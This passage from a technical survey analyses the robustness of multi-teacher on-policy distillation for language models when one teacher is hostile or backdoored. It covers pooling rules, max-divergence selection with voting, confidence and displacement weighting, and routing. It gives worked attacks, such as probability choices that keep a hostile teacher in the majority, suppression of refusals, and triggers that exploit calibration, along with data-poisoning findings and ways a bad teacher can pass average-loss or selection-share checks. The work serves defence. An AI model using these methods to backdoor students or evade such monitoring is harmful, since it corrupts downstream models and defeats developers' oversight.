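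### What the logarithmic pool does better

An honest teacher can also veto a token in the logarithmic pool. Suppose one of the four honest teachers is a safety specialist that gives C a probability of one in a million and divides the rest between A and B in the usual ratio. The hostile teacher attacks as before, with one in a million on A and B. The two vetoes largely cancel, and the logarithmic pool gives C about 0.19, compared with 0.26 in the linear pool, so the logarithmic pool isn't always worse on safety. The veto helps the developer if the safety teacher gives very low probabilities to the right tokens and the attacker can't go much lower. But the attacker can choose its probabilities with the pool in mind, while the safety teacher's come from ordinary training.

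The logarithmic pool also handles a merely uninformative teacher better. Di and colleagues consider an expert with 90% of the weight and a second teacher that spreads its probability evenly over ten possible responses. If the expert gives the correct response a probability of 0.99, the linear pool gives it 0.90 and the logarithmic pool 0.98. The logarithmic pool does better whenever the expert's probability is above about 0.76. They suggest this is one reason OPD seems to cause less forgetting in students than training on teachers' text.

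The comparison reverses when the second teacher is misleading. The linear pool always gives the correct response a probability of at least 0.89, the expert's own contribution, whereas the probability from the logarithmic pool can fall towards zero. Di and colleagues prove that this can happen however small the misleading teacher's weight is. But when the expert is this confident and has this much weight, the second teacher would have to give the correct response a probability of around 10⁻¹⁸ to bring the pooled probability down to 0.5.

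Even an uninformative teacher can distort the pooled distribution over a long response. In another of their examples, an expert with 90% of the weight gives the correct first token probability 0.99. The expert is confident at every later step if the first token is correct, but splits its probability equally between two options at each step if it is wrong. The second teacher gives both options equal probability throughout. The logarithmic pool of whole responses favours openings with many plausible continuations, and the wrong token has far more of them. With 40 tokens, the correct opening's probability falls to about 0.85, and from 68 tokens the wrong opening is more likely. Computing the pool separately at each token avoids this, because the target for the first token then doesn't depend on what follows.

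### Averaging honest specialists has a cost

Averaging protects the student only if the uncorrupted teachers give useful predictions on prompts from each other's domains, and specialists often don't. Sun and colleagues used reverse KL to distill three specialists (mathematics, code and instruction following) into a three-billion-parameter student. Sending each prompt to the matching specialist closed 94% of the gap between the starting student and the specialists, while giving all three equal weight on every prompt closed 54%. In code, for example, the student scored 20.5 with routing and 18.7 with equal weights, against 21.3 for the specialist.

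This experiment had no hostile teacher. Under those conditions, a developer who switched from routing to equal weights would lose nearly half of the improvement. The switch would keep a hostile mathematics teacher from having all the weight on mathematics prompts, but it provides little protection with three teachers and reverse KL. In the table above, C is 0.95 for a pool of that size.

### Balanced losses can hide one-sided influence

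The calculations so far assume that the student receives each teacher's full distribution. Developers often send only the probabilities of the most likely tokens, to save bandwidth and computation. This can discard the low probabilities that honest teachers assign to a token the corrupted teacher favors.

Shen and colleagues found this with two benign teachers, one specialised in calling software tools and the other in answering directly. Both started from the same nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model as the student, and each prompt went to the matching teacher. After distillation, the student called a tool on 14.2% of the prompts that needed a direct answer, up from 7.2% before. The teachers' average losses did not reveal this increase. Across the training methods, the tool teacher's average divergence per token was 0.95 to 1.03 times the other teacher's, a difference within the margin of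 error.

Each teacher returned its 32 most likely tokens. The direct-answer teacher's 32 covered 99.99% of its probability but included the token that opens a tool call on only 0.4% of its prompts. The loss ignored tokens outside the list, so this teacher almost never lowered the student's probability for the tool-call token. The tool teacher ranked that token first on all its prompts and raised the student's probability for it.

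To test this explanation, Shen and colleagues added the missing token back at every position in the direct-answer prompts, with the probability the teacher had given it. Unnecessary tool calls fell to 3.7%. Adding an irrelevant token of similar probability instead left them at 13.3%. Restoring the missing token also reduced the share of necessary tool calls that the student made, from 91.5% to 79.1%. Restoring it only at the first position hardly helped, because the student then started its tool calls later in the response. The full set of tests covers one model family, but a Llama teacher had the same gap. Its tool-call token was missing even from its 256 most likely tokens on all 500 prompts the team checked.

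The same gap could favour the attacker if one teacher is hostile. The honest teachers would probably leave out the tokens to which they assign the lowest probability. If the developer computes each teacher's loss only over that teacher's own list, the hostile teacher may be the only one training the student on such a token, whatever its nominal weight. Nobody seems to have tested this with an attacker.

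The experiment also shows why average loss is a poor way to monitor a teacher's influence. The 1% of tokens with the largest divergence accounted for about 41% of the total divergence. When Shen and colleagues replayed 3,000 prompts, more than half of the total squared divergence came from 80 responses in which the student answered directly but the tool teacher would have called a tool. A teacher can change a student's behaviour through a few such decisions while agreeing with the other teachers nearly everywhere else.

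### More clean prompts may not dilute a backdoor

Experiments on poisoned training data suggest that diluting a hostile teacher, by giving the honest teachers more prompts of their own, offers little protection against a backdoor. Dilution differs from averaging because the honest teachers still don't score the hostile teacher's prompts.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using more text for the larger models. They mixed in documents that contained a trigger followed by gibberish. At every size, 250 such documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B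 to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than the amount of clean data.

These models learned from text rather than from teachers' probabilities, so the exact numbers probably don't carry over, but the reason for the pattern may well apply. The clean data didn't contain the trigger, so nothing in it contradicted the backdoor. Similarly, in a routed pool, ten times as many coding prompts would not contradict a backdoored mathematics teacher on its own triggered prompts. Averaging does contradict it, because the honest teachers score the triggered prompts too. In a linear pool of five, their refusals keep 80% of the weight on those prompts, however few there are.

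Souly and colleagues found that training a poisoned model on only clean data slowly weakened its backdoor. The order of training may therefore matter more than the proportions. A final stage with only honest teachers might help more than mixing in the same prompts from the start, although Souly and colleagues' results on how quickly a backdoor fades varied too much to support a rule.

### When clean data makes the poison stronger

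Adding clean data can also help a backdoor transfer to the student. Clarke and colleagues told a Qwen3 8B model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 lists contained no German, and a student trained on them alone never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the instruction, the student answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to no others. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

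The team calls this homeopathic learning and found it in several other settings. A student trained only on examples of a model gaming its tests gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under the system prompt used in those examples. With the same amount of training but 80% clean examples, the rate was 15.7%. A small image classifier trained without a teacher mislabelled 9.8% of digits carrying a trigger patch before the team added clean digits to its training data, and 60.5% afterwards.

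Their explanation is that poisoned examples on their own are ambiguous. Every one contains both the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (Michael), so the student can attribute the unwanted trait to either. Training tends to attribute it to the task, which is the more prominent feature, and the trait then doesn't show up in ordinary conversation. Clean examples of the same task rule that out and leave the trigger. A simple regression model gives the share of the trait that the student shows when the trigger appears in conversation:

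Share = 1 / [1 + c/P + c/(a + sN)]

P is the number of poisoned examples, N is the number of clean ones, and s is how similar the clean examples are to the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the student's resistance to attributing the trait to the task and to the trigger, with c much larger. With the team's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, the share is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 clean examples with s = 1 raises it to 0.76. If the clean data is unrelated (s = 0), the share stays at 0.03 however much is added. The team chose the constants by hand, so the model's close match to the German experiment is not strong evidence for it.

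The experiments support the role of similarity. When general instructions replaced the clean lists, the German answers disappeared. In the test-gaming experiment, the misalignment rate was 9.7% with general instructions as the clean data and 6.0% with mathematics problems. Without the trigger names, the student never answered in German in any of the nine settings tested.

That last result suggests that the effect of honest data depends on whether the bad teacher's flaw has a trigger. If a misaligned teacher's flaw has no trigger, honest data may dilute it. Clarke and colleagues cite work by Simon Schrodi and colleagues in which drawing 25% of the data from an unbiased teacher nearly eliminated subliminal transfer. If the teacher is backdoored, honest data of the same kind can instead teach the student when to misbehave.

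A pool that routes each prompt to a specialist teacher may create a trigger by accident. Clarke and colleagues suggest that one specialist's field could act as the trigger, while the other specialists' outputs provide the clean contrast. A student of a misaligned mathematics teacher might then misbehave only on mathematics, where few developers would test for it. They haven't tested this, and prompts from different fields may be too dissimilar for the effect to be strong. Their language experiments also used small models and almost always used LoRA.

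Averaging should limit the problem, though this too is inference. If all five teachers score every prompt and the student learns the linear pool, clean prompts can help the student recognise the trigger, but the target on triggered prompts still gives C a probability of only 0.28. Routing has no such ceiling. In both cases, a developer can't clear a teacher by distilling a trial student from it alone, since the German-speaking teacher would have passed that test with a student that gave no German answers.

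## What happens when the student follows the most divergent teacher?

Max-divergence selection on its own lets any teacher that is far enough from the student take control, however many honest teachers are in the pool. Taking a majority vote among the teachers first blocks crude attacks but does not stop every attack. There seems to be no published test of either version with a hostile teacher, so the attacks below are based on calculations, not experiments.

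### Why a distant teacher might have more to teach

A teacher that agrees exactly with the student gives it nothing to learn. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* that a larger teacher with better scores can also teach it little. They distilled a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters from two 7B teachers. The first came from the student's own training pipeline and improved the student only a little. The second was the same 7B model after further reinforcement learning had given it new skills, and it improved the student much more.

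Large disagreements also seem to carry much of the useful signal from a single teacher. In *TIP*, Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) looked at tokens where the student was confident and the teacher strongly disagreed, which made up 3–15% of all tokens. Training only on such tokens, fewer than 10% of the total, nearly matched training on every token.

Those results support choosing positions by disagreement, but choosing teachers that way is riskier because the teacher that disagrees most with the student may be wrong rather than correcting it.

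### How MTA-OPSD picks a teacher for each token

Luo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Every Token Needs Its Own Teacher*, built a method called MTA-OPSD around max-divergence selection. It is a form of self-distillation, in which the teacher is the student's own model with extra information in its prompt. Here the information is a worked solution to the problem. One teacher sees the full solution, and six see half or three-quarters of it, taken from the beginning, the end or a random place. All seven see the final answer. Training then works as follows:

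1. The student writes a response without seeing the solution.
2. At each token, every teacher computes its own next-token distribution.
3. A teacher votes for the token the student wrote if it gives that token a higher probability than the student did, and against it otherwise.
4. The method discards the teachers on the losing side.
5. Of the remaining teachers, the one with the largest KL divergence from the student supplies the target for that token.

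The design came from a pilot study on 64 mathematics problems. The team interrupted the student's answer, let a teacher continue it for up to 256 tokens, and had the student finish it. The gain in accuracy over the student's unaided answers measured how useful that teacher was at that point. With seven teachers, seven positions per answer and two models, the study took 75,264 generations.

- The most useful teacher changed within an answer. Two positions in the same answer shared it only about half the time.
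- The most useful teacher was on the majority side in 78–91% of cases. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the majority always includes at least four of the seven teachers.
- On the majority side, the farthest teacher raised accuracy by 2.4 points for the 1.7B model and 2.8 for the 4B model. The nearest teacher raised it by 0.6 and 1.2.

The team then trained 1.7B, 4B and 8B models, whose average scores on three mathematics benchmarks rose by 5.9, 1.5 and 2.8 points. For the 1.7B model, they also compared different ways of using the same seven teachers:

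| Rule at each token | Average score |
|---|---|
| No distillation | 51.1 |
| Farthest teacher, no vote | 52.9 |
| Vote, then nearest teacher | 53.3 |
| Random teacher | 53.6 |
| Average of all teachers' losses | 53.7 |
| Vote, then random teacher | 56.6 |
| Vote, then farthest teacher | 57.0 |

Following the most divergent teacher without a vote was the worst way to use the pool, even though no teacher was adversarial and every teacher had the correct answer in its prompt. Adding the vote produced most of the improvement. Choosing the most divergent teacher after the vote scored only 0.4 points higher than choosing at random, which may be noise because the team reported each method's best checkpoint on the test problems and gave no error bars. The best teacher used alone reached 56.2.

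### Without a vote, one hostile teacher takes over

In the five-teacher example, suppose the student currently gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The honest teachers, which give them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, have a reverse KL divergence of 0.09 from the student. A hostile teacher that gives A and B probabilities of one in a million each, and C the rest, has a divergence of 10. The rule picks the hostile teacher every time, and the sway reaches its maximum of 0.9.

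The attacker doesn't need to be this extreme, or to know exactly what the other teachers will output. A teacher with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 has a divergence of 0.19, twice that of the honest teachers. Adding honest teachers doesn't help, because the student still follows whichever teacher is farthest, so the decision breakdown is one teacher for a pool of any size.

This rule is especially vulnerable to a backdoored teacher. On clean prompts, the teacher behaves like the others and supplies about a fifth of the targets in a pool of five. On triggered prompts, its outputs become extreme and it supplies all of the targets. If 0.5% of prompts contain the trigger, its overall share rises only from 20% to 20.4%. Luo, Ma and colleagues monitored how often their method picked each teacher and found a fairly even spread, but a backdoored teacher could pass the same check. On triggered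 prompts, linear averaging would leave the other four teachers with 80% of the weight, whereas this rule gives them none until the student has moved a long way towards the backdoored teacher.

### Minimising the largest divergence

The student moves only part of the way to the hostile teacher's distribution. As it gets closer, its divergence from the honest teachers grows, and once they are the farthest, the rule switches to them. Each step reduces whichever divergence is currently largest, so max-divergence selection is a way of minimising the student's largest divergence from any teacher. A developer might choose this minimax objective so that the student doesn't neglect any teacher.

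The solution follows from the averaging identities. The largest of several divergences equals the largest weighted average of them, since the weights can all go to one teacher. The weighted sum is linear in the weights and convex in the student's probabilities, so the minimum and maximum can change places:

min over q of maxᵢ KL(q || pᵢ) = max over w of min over q of Σ wᵢ KL(q || pᵢ) = max over w of [−ln Z(w)]

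For any fixed weights, the best student is the logarithmic pool. The minimax student is therefore also a logarithmic pool, with the weights that make the remaining loss as large as possible. Those weights favour disagreement, so an outlier gets a large weight. With forward KL the same argument gives a linear pool. The table shows C's final probability when one teacher is hostile and the others are honest, compared with 0.10 for the honest teachers alone:

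| Objective | Five teachers | Ten teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Average forward KL | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Average reverse KL | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Largest forward KL | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Largest reverse KL | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Under forward KL, the hostile teacher has an effective weight of 0.54 in both pools. Under reverse KL, its effective weight is only about 0.25, but its near-zero probabilities for A and B still pull down the student's probabilities for them. Doubling the pool dilutes the attack under averaging but has no effect under the minimax objective, because ten honest teachers at the same distance from the student count no more than one.

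The closest experiment applies the minimax idea to fields instead of to teachers scoring the same prompt. In *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) distilled mathematics, code and instruction-following specialists into a 3B student, with one teacher per prompt. A standard minimax scheduler repeatedly multiplied each field's weight by a factor that grew with that field's current divergence. During one run, the divergence for code briefly reached about 30 times its usual level. Code's weight rose from 0.30 to 0.56 and stayed high until training ended, although code was no longer the worst field. When the scheduler used raw divergences, without adjusting for each teacher's usual level, code eventually received the whole training budget.

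Their revised scheduler has three safeguards:

- It changes the allocation only slightly when differences between fields are within the noise.
- It clips each new divergence to a range around the recent median.
- It defines the worst field as the one that has slipped furthest from its own best level, and limits how much extra budget that field can receive.

In a test on a recorded run, a one-step spike of 64 times the normal level still shifted the budget 40 steps later, by 0.027 without clipping and by 0.002 with clipping.

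The team also corrupted the code teacher by adding random noise to its log-probabilities from step 30, which raised its divergence about 2.5 times. The revised scheduler barely changed code's share of the prompts, while a competing method cut it to 18%. The revised scheduler's student ended closer to its teachers in both code and mathematics. This is a good result if the teacher is a faulty scoring service, because its errors average out, but cutting the share might have been better against a hostile teacher. The safeguards limit how many prompts a teacher gets, but not what the student learns from it on those prompts.

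### What the vote stops, and what it misses

When the student writes A, MTA-OPSD's vote would stop the crude attacker, which puts nearly all its probability on C, because the honest teachers vote for A and the attacker votes against it. But when the student writes B, all five teachers vote against that token, so the attacker is in the majority and the student follows it because it diverges most.

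A subtler attacker can stay in the majority more often. Suppose the hostile teacher gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.51, 0 and 0.49:

| Token the student writes | Student | Honest teachers | Hostile teacher | Hostile teacher in the majority? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.7 (for) | 0.51 (for) | Yes |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 (against) | About 0 (against) | Yes |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 (against) | 0.49 (for) | No |

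The student outputs A or B 80% of the time. In both cases the hostile teacher remains after the vote and is by far the most divergent from the student, at 3.6 if "about 0" means one in a million. The rule therefore picks it about 80% of the time, and the target then gives C a probability of 0.49. A teacher with less suspicious probabilities of 0.51, 0.10 and 0.39 would be picked just as often.

The attack works because each vote concerns only the token that the student wrote. A teacher only has to give A more than 0.5 to vote for it, or B less than 0.3 to vote against it, and can place the remaining probability anywhere. The KL comparison then covers the whole distribution and favours the surviving teacher whose distribution diverges most from the student's.

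The 80% figure describes one moment in training. Once the student gives A more than 0.51, this hostile teacher votes against A while the honest teachers still vote for it, and once B falls below 0.2, they outvote it on B too. With small, noise-free steps, the student would end at the honest target. An attacker who knows the honest probabilities can do better by using 0.7, 0 and 0.3, which match the honest teachers on A, so the hostile vote on A always agrees with theirs. The student then settles at about 0.83, 0.01 and 0.15, where it is equally far from the honest and hostile teachers.

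In that case the sway is 0.19, compared with 0.75 for the student that minimises the largest reverse KL without a vote. The vote can therefore help a lot, although other attacks may do better. C rises only from 0.10 to 0.15, but B, a reasonable alternative, almost disappears. If B were the start of a safety warning, suppressing it could be enough for the attacker.

Even a crude backdoor could reach the student once the student is close to the honest teachers, because the vote ignores the size of a disagreement. Suppose the student refuses a triggered request with probability 0.96, the honest teachers with 0.95 and the hostile teacher with 0.10. When the student writes the refusal, the honest teachers vote against it because their probability is 0.01 lower. The hostile teacher votes the same way and is much farther from the student, so it supplies the target.

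In practice, the honest teachers would fall on both sides of the student. With five teachers, the hostile one prevails if at least two of the four honest teachers also vote against the refusal. If each does so with probability one half, the chance of this is 69% when they vote independently and 50% when they always vote together.

The honest teachers would then pull the student back, but more weakly. In this example, the hostile teacher pushes on the refusal's score with a strength of 0.21. If the student's refusal probability fell to 0.94, the honest teachers would push back with a strength of 0.011, about a nineteenth as much. A backdoored teacher could therefore keep the student's refusal rate below the honest level without winning most of the votes. The size of the gap would depend on the step size and how often the backdoored teacher won.

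Pools with an even number of teachers have a further weakness because their votes can tie. MTA-OPSD breaks ties by the sign of the summed log-ratios of teacher to student probability, so one teacher that gives the token a probability of one in a million can outweigh several that mildly favour it. Luo, Ma and colleagues used seven teachers, which avoids ordinary ties.

The developer could limit the damage by picking a random teacher from the majority instead of the farthest one. The hostile teacher in the table would then supply 16% of the targets instead of 80%. In a pool of five, it could never supply more than a third of them, because the majority has at least three members. In the MTA-OPSD experiment, the change lowered the score by 0.4 points.

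### Large disagreement is often unlearnable

A teacher that diverges greatly from the student can also ruin training without an attacker. In *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) distilled into a 1.5B mathematics model using reverse KL. Training was stable with a 7B teacher from the same family, but with a 30B teacher from a newer family, scores fell, gradients spiked and responses grew uncontrollably long within about 100 steps. Ma and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they replaced their mathematics specialist.

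Liu and colleagues attribute this to a lopsided reward. The penalty has no limit when the teacher gives the student's token almost no probability, while large positive rewards are rare because the student seldom writes tokens it considers unlikely. A single bad sample can therefore outweigh many good ones. Max-divergence selection would pick the teachers that produce these large penalties.

To fix this, they trained the student directly on the teacher's most likely token, alongside reinforcement learning. A 7B student trained this way averaged 45.6 on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.4 for reinforcement learning alone and 25.7 for on-policy distillation alone. With a hostile teacher, this method could backfire, because it can quickly teach the student to write tokens it otherwise almost never would.

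Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Disagreement Is Learnable*, tried to separate useful disagreement from the rest. They call a token teachable if the teacher disagrees with the student but puts most of its probability on tokens the student already considers plausible, usually its top 16. With both quantities scaled from 0 to 1, the scores are:

Learnable disagreement = disagreement × coverage

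Incompatible disagreement = disagreement × (1 − coverage)

Coverage is the share of the teacher's probability that falls on the student's top tokens. To test the scores, the team saved a set of partial responses, trained the student, and measured how much closer it moved to the teacher at the same positions in those responses. Learnable disagreement predicted this improvement about twice as strongly as incompatible disagreement, with standardised coefficients of about 0.087 and 0.043.

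Choosing positions by raw divergence still worked better than choosing them at random. When the student trained on only about 3% of positions, its divergence from the teacher fell by 0.047 if the positions were chosen by teachability, 0.033 by raw divergence and 0.021 at random. Teachability's advantage over raw divergence was small on benchmarks, where a 4B student trained on 10% of positions averaged 54.7 with teachability and 53.8 with raw divergence.

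Teachability measures whether a student can learn a behaviour, regardless of whether that behaviour is desirable. It would probably filter out a backdoor that produces gibberish, because gibberish is rarely among the student's top tokens. The hostile teacher that assigns probabilities of 0.51, 0 and 0.49 to A, B and C would pass easily, since A and C are both plausible to the student. Wang and colleagues warn that unsafe behaviour can still transfer when it is locally learnable for the student.

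A teacher's distance from the student also doesn't indicate whether a change is an improvement. Li, Zuo and colleagues took a 1.5B model that had improved through reinforcement learning and distilled it from an earlier checkpoint of the same model. The student lost almost all its gains. It fell to the same level when distilled from a 7B teacher that had scored slightly higher than it.

The opposite rule picks the most central teacher. *Krum-Inspired Central Teacher Selection and Residual Channel Bottlenecks for Efficient DeepSC* (Eid, Jammoul and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to transmit sentences over a noisy channel. From five teachers that differed only in their random seeds, it chose the one with the smallest total squared distance to the others. The student scored 0.773 on a measure of word overlap, compared with 0.751 when it learned from the teachers' average. The rule picked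 the same teacher for every batch in a run, and none of the teachers was hostile, so the result supports using centrality to choose among similar teachers but doesn't test the rule's robustness. In the five-teacher example, this rule would always pick an honest teacher, but like other robust rules it could reject a lone expert.

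## Does weighting teachers by confidence or expertise help?

When no teacher is compromised, weighting improves the student, at best by about as much as sending each prompt to the right specialist. If an attacker controls one teacher, the outcome depends on where the evidence of each teacher's reliability comes from. The attacker can fake any evidence that comes from that teacher's outputs. Labels and checked answers are harder to fake, but they cover only the inputs that someone checked. No published work seems to test these weighting rules with a compromised teacher, so the attacks below are calculated from the formulas.

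### Confidence measured by entropy

The simplest measure of a teacher's confidence is the entropy of its distribution, H(p) = −Σ p(v) ln p(v). Entropy is zero when the teacher puts all its probability on one token, and it grows as the probability spreads out. Entropy weighting gives teacher i the weight

wᵢ = exp(−H(pᵢ)/τ) / Σ exp(−H(pⱼ)/τ)

where a lower temperature τ favours confident teachers more strongly.

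In the five-teacher example, the honest teachers have an entropy of 0.80, and a hostile teacher that puts all its probability on C has an entropy of zero. The table shows the resulting targets. For the logarithmic pool, the hostile teacher again assigns A and B a probability of one in a million each.

| Weights | Hostile teacher's weight | A, linear pool | C, linear pool | C, logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
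| Equal | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| Entropy, τ = 1 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.97 |
| Entropy, τ = 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.998 |

At τ = 1, the hostile teacher's weight is just below 0.375, the threshold at which C overtakes A in the linear pool. Halving the temperature doubles the exponent and makes C the top token. The attacker doesn't have to weaken its attack to gain this weight, because putting all its probability on C was already its best attack on a plain average. Doubling the pool to ten teachers lowers the hostile teacher's entropy weight to 0.20 at τ = 1 and 0.36 at τ = 0.5.

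The attacker gains most where the honest teachers' predictions have high entropy. If the honest teachers refuse a request with probability 0.99, entropy weighting at τ = 1 raises the hostile teacher's weight only to 0.21. If they spread their probability evenly over ten tokens, as they might mid-sentence, the hostile teacher's weight rises to 0.71.

Entropy weighting can also fail when no teacher is corrupted. Zhang, Chen and Wang (2022), in *Confidence-Aware Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation*, objected that it favours confident predictions whether or not they are correct. They compared it with plain averaging on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, using three uncorrupted teachers. Entropy weighting was more accurate in six of seven pairings of teacher and student designs, but its average advantage was only about 0.3 percentage points. When the three teachers had different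 designs, it was half a point less accurate than averaging.

*H-OPD* (Yin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to models that reason about images. It combines a teacher that sees the image with a text-only teacher that reads a written description of it. At each token, the student trains on a linear pool of their predictions, weighted by entropy. A two-billion-parameter student averaged 53.5 on 11 benchmarks, compared with 51.1 when it learned from the image teacher alone. With larger teachers, the scores were 54.6 and 51.7.

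Much of that gain may come from having a second teacher. In an ablation, lowering the temperature τ from 1.5 to 0.5 moved the weights further from equal but raised one mathematics benchmark only from 66.2 to 66.8 and another from 32.3 to 33.5. Yin and colleagues report using τ = 1, but their main results match the run at 0.5, which is more dangerous. At that temperature, a hostile teacher that is certain of its answer would get a weight of 0.83 in a pool of two if the honest teacher had the probabilities in the example. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that low entropy doesn't always mean a teacher is right.

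Sun and colleagues compare weightings more directly, using the same three specialist teachers in mathematics, code and instruction following. When each training prompt needed one skill, their version of entropy weighting scored 28.4 and equal weights scored 28.0. When most prompts needed two skills, the scores were 28.9 and 27.7. Entropy weighting therefore brings a modest gain when no teacher is compromised, but it gives an attacker who controls one teacher an easy way to increase that teacher's influence.

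### Confidence stated after a debate

Teachers can also report their confidence in words. In Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MAD-OPD*, two teachers first answer the student's current prompt independently, then read each other's answers and revise their own. Each then reports a confidence c from 0 to 100, which sets its weight:

wᵢ = exp(cᵢ/100) / Σ exp(cⱼ/100)

The two teachers then score the student's text with the whole debate in their context.

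Confidence-weighted debate ranked first overall in all six combinations of teachers and student tested. With teachers of 14 and 8 billion parameters and a 4-billion-parameter student, it averaged 25.7 on tool-use benchmarks and 48.1 on coding benchmarks. Distillation from the 14B teacher alone gave 23.3 and 44.4. Debate with equal weights gave 24.0 and 46.6, so confidence weighting added 1.7 and 1.5 points. The tool-use scores come from single runs.

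Wang and colleagues argue that the teachers' confidence need not be accurate, because the formula cancels any bias that all the teachers share and the confidence ranking only has to match quality on average. In the worst case they consider, confidence is uninformative and the weights become equal. A hostile teacher can make the result worse than equal weighting by reporting a confidence of 100 whenever it attacks.

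The formula limits how much a hostile teacher gains from reporting a high score, because no teacher's weight can exceed another's by more than a factor of e, about 2.7. In a pool of five, a hostile teacher that reports 100 while the others report 70 has a weight of 0.25. Its weight would pass 0.375 only if the others reported less than about 12.

The debate may be a bigger risk than the weights. Honest teachers have the hostile teacher's arguments in context while they score the student, so a persuasive argument could shift the probabilities they assign. Setting the hostile teacher's weight to zero at the end would not undo that shift.

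### Distance from a shared reference model

Sun and colleagues built their own method, TrustMOPD, on the idea that training a specialist changes a model most on prompts from its speciality. They measure each teacher's distance from a reference, the model from which all the specialists started. At each token:

1. For each of the student's 128 most likely tokens, compute ln[pₖ(v) / p_ref(v)], the teacher's change from the reference, and subtract the average over those tokens.
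2. Square the results, add them up and take the square root. This is the teacher's displacement, ρₖ.
3. Divide by μₖ, the teacher's average displacement on calibration prompts, which the developer measures before training and then keeps fixed.
4. Raise the resulting score to the seventh power and rescale so that the weights add up to one:

wₖ = (ρₖ/μₖ)⁷ / Σ (ρⱼ/μⱼ)⁷

Step 3 is necessary because some specialists move further than others whatever the prompt. On mathematics prompts, the code teacher's average displacement was 6.33, compared with 4.08 for the mathematics teacher.

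TrustMOPD closed 91.5% of the gap between the starting student and the specialists when each prompt needed one skill, compared with 54.4% for the best alternative that used no field labels. When 72% of the prompts combined two skills, it closed 98.0%, compared with 54.5%. Routing by field closed 94% on the single-skill prompts, which is effectively a tie with TrustMOPD because the whole gap is only 5.6 points and scores varied by about half a point between training runs. Weighting teachers by their divergence from the student, a softer relative of max-divergence selection, did no better than equal weights on single-skill prompts and slightly worse on mixed ones.

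The calibration protects against a teacher that is extreme on every input. That teacher's large displacement also raises its own μₖ, so its score stays near one and its weight near an equal share. But the training loss is a weighted sum of reverse KLs, so the target is a logarithmic pool, where C reaches 0.71 even at equal weights.

A backdoored teacher could turn the calibration to its advantage. This is an inference from the formula. Suppose the teacher departs little from the reference on calibration prompts, so that its μₖ is small, and departs much further when the trigger appears. If the four honest teachers have scores of 1 on the triggered prompt, the hostile teacher's weight is:

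| Hostile teacher's score on the triggered prompt | Weight with exponent 3 | Weight with exponent 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1.5 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.998 |

A teacher that moves twice as far from the reference as it usually does would get 97% of the weight. The target would then be almost exactly that teacher's distribution, so the teacher could control the outcome without extreme probabilities. It also wouldn't have to move further than the honest teachers in absolute terms. The mathematics and code teachers had average displacements of 3.6 and 7.5 on the single-skill prompts. A hostile teacher with an average of 0.5 would reach a score of 10 with a displacement of 5.

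Including the trigger in the calibration prompts would hardly help. If the trigger appeared in 0.5% of them and multiplied the teacher's displacement by ten, the average would rise by 4.5% and the triggered score would still be about 9.6. Lowering the exponent to 3 reduced performance slightly on single-skill prompts and by about 1.1 points on mixed ones, but a teacher with a score of 2 would still get two-thirds of the weight.

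The developer can't treat high scores alone as suspicious, because uncorrupted specialist teachers have them too. Before distillation, the instruction-following teacher averaged 6.87 on prompts from its own field, while the other two averaged 0.54 and 0.47. During training, it received 99% of the weight on those prompts. The displacement measures how far a teacher has moved but not in which direction, so expertise and tampering can produce the same score.

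### Routing by field

With domain routing, the method behind MiMo-V2-Flash, the developer bases each teacher's weight on prompt labels and on tests of each specialist in its field. Nothing a teacher outputs during distillation changes its weight, so a compromised mathematics teacher can't gain influence over coding prompts by producing high-confidence outputs.

On mathematics prompts, though, the specialist has all the weight, and in the five-teacher example its sway is 0.9, the maximum. Routing leaves out the other teachers because they would dilute the specialist's output, but only their outputs could contradict it.

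A teacher's field is also weaker evidence of reliability than it sounds. In *Learn from Whoever Is Right*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained specialists in chemistry, materials science and physics and tested them on the questions later used to train the student. The specialist in a question's field answered correctly only 52.9% of the time. On physics questions, the chemistry teacher was more accurate than the physics teacher. At least one of the three was right on 65.7% of questions, so a developer who could tell which teacher was right on each question would have a correct teacher more often than one who chose by field.

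### Agreement with true labels

If the developer knows the correct answer to every training input, the weights can depend on it. Zhang, Chen and Wang proposed this for image classifiers in 2022, under the name CA-MKD. Each teacher's loss Lₖ is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives the true class, and with K teachers the weights are:

wₖ = [1/(K − 1)] × [1 − exp(Lₖ) / Σ exp(Lⱼ)]

Suppose A is the true class in the five-teacher example. The hostile teacher assigns A a probability of one in a million, so its confidence in a wrong class reduces its weight to about one in a million, and the honest teachers share the rest. Zhang and colleagues smooth all the probabilities before computing the weights, which would leave the hostile teacher with a weight of about 0.05.

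The formula also helps against an attacker by capping each teacher's weight at 1/(K − 1), which is 0.25 in a pool of five. Even if the attacker had changed the label to C, the hostile teacher's weight would be 0.24 without smoothing, below the 0.375 it needs in a linear pool. With three teachers the cap is 0.5, which is too high to help in this example.

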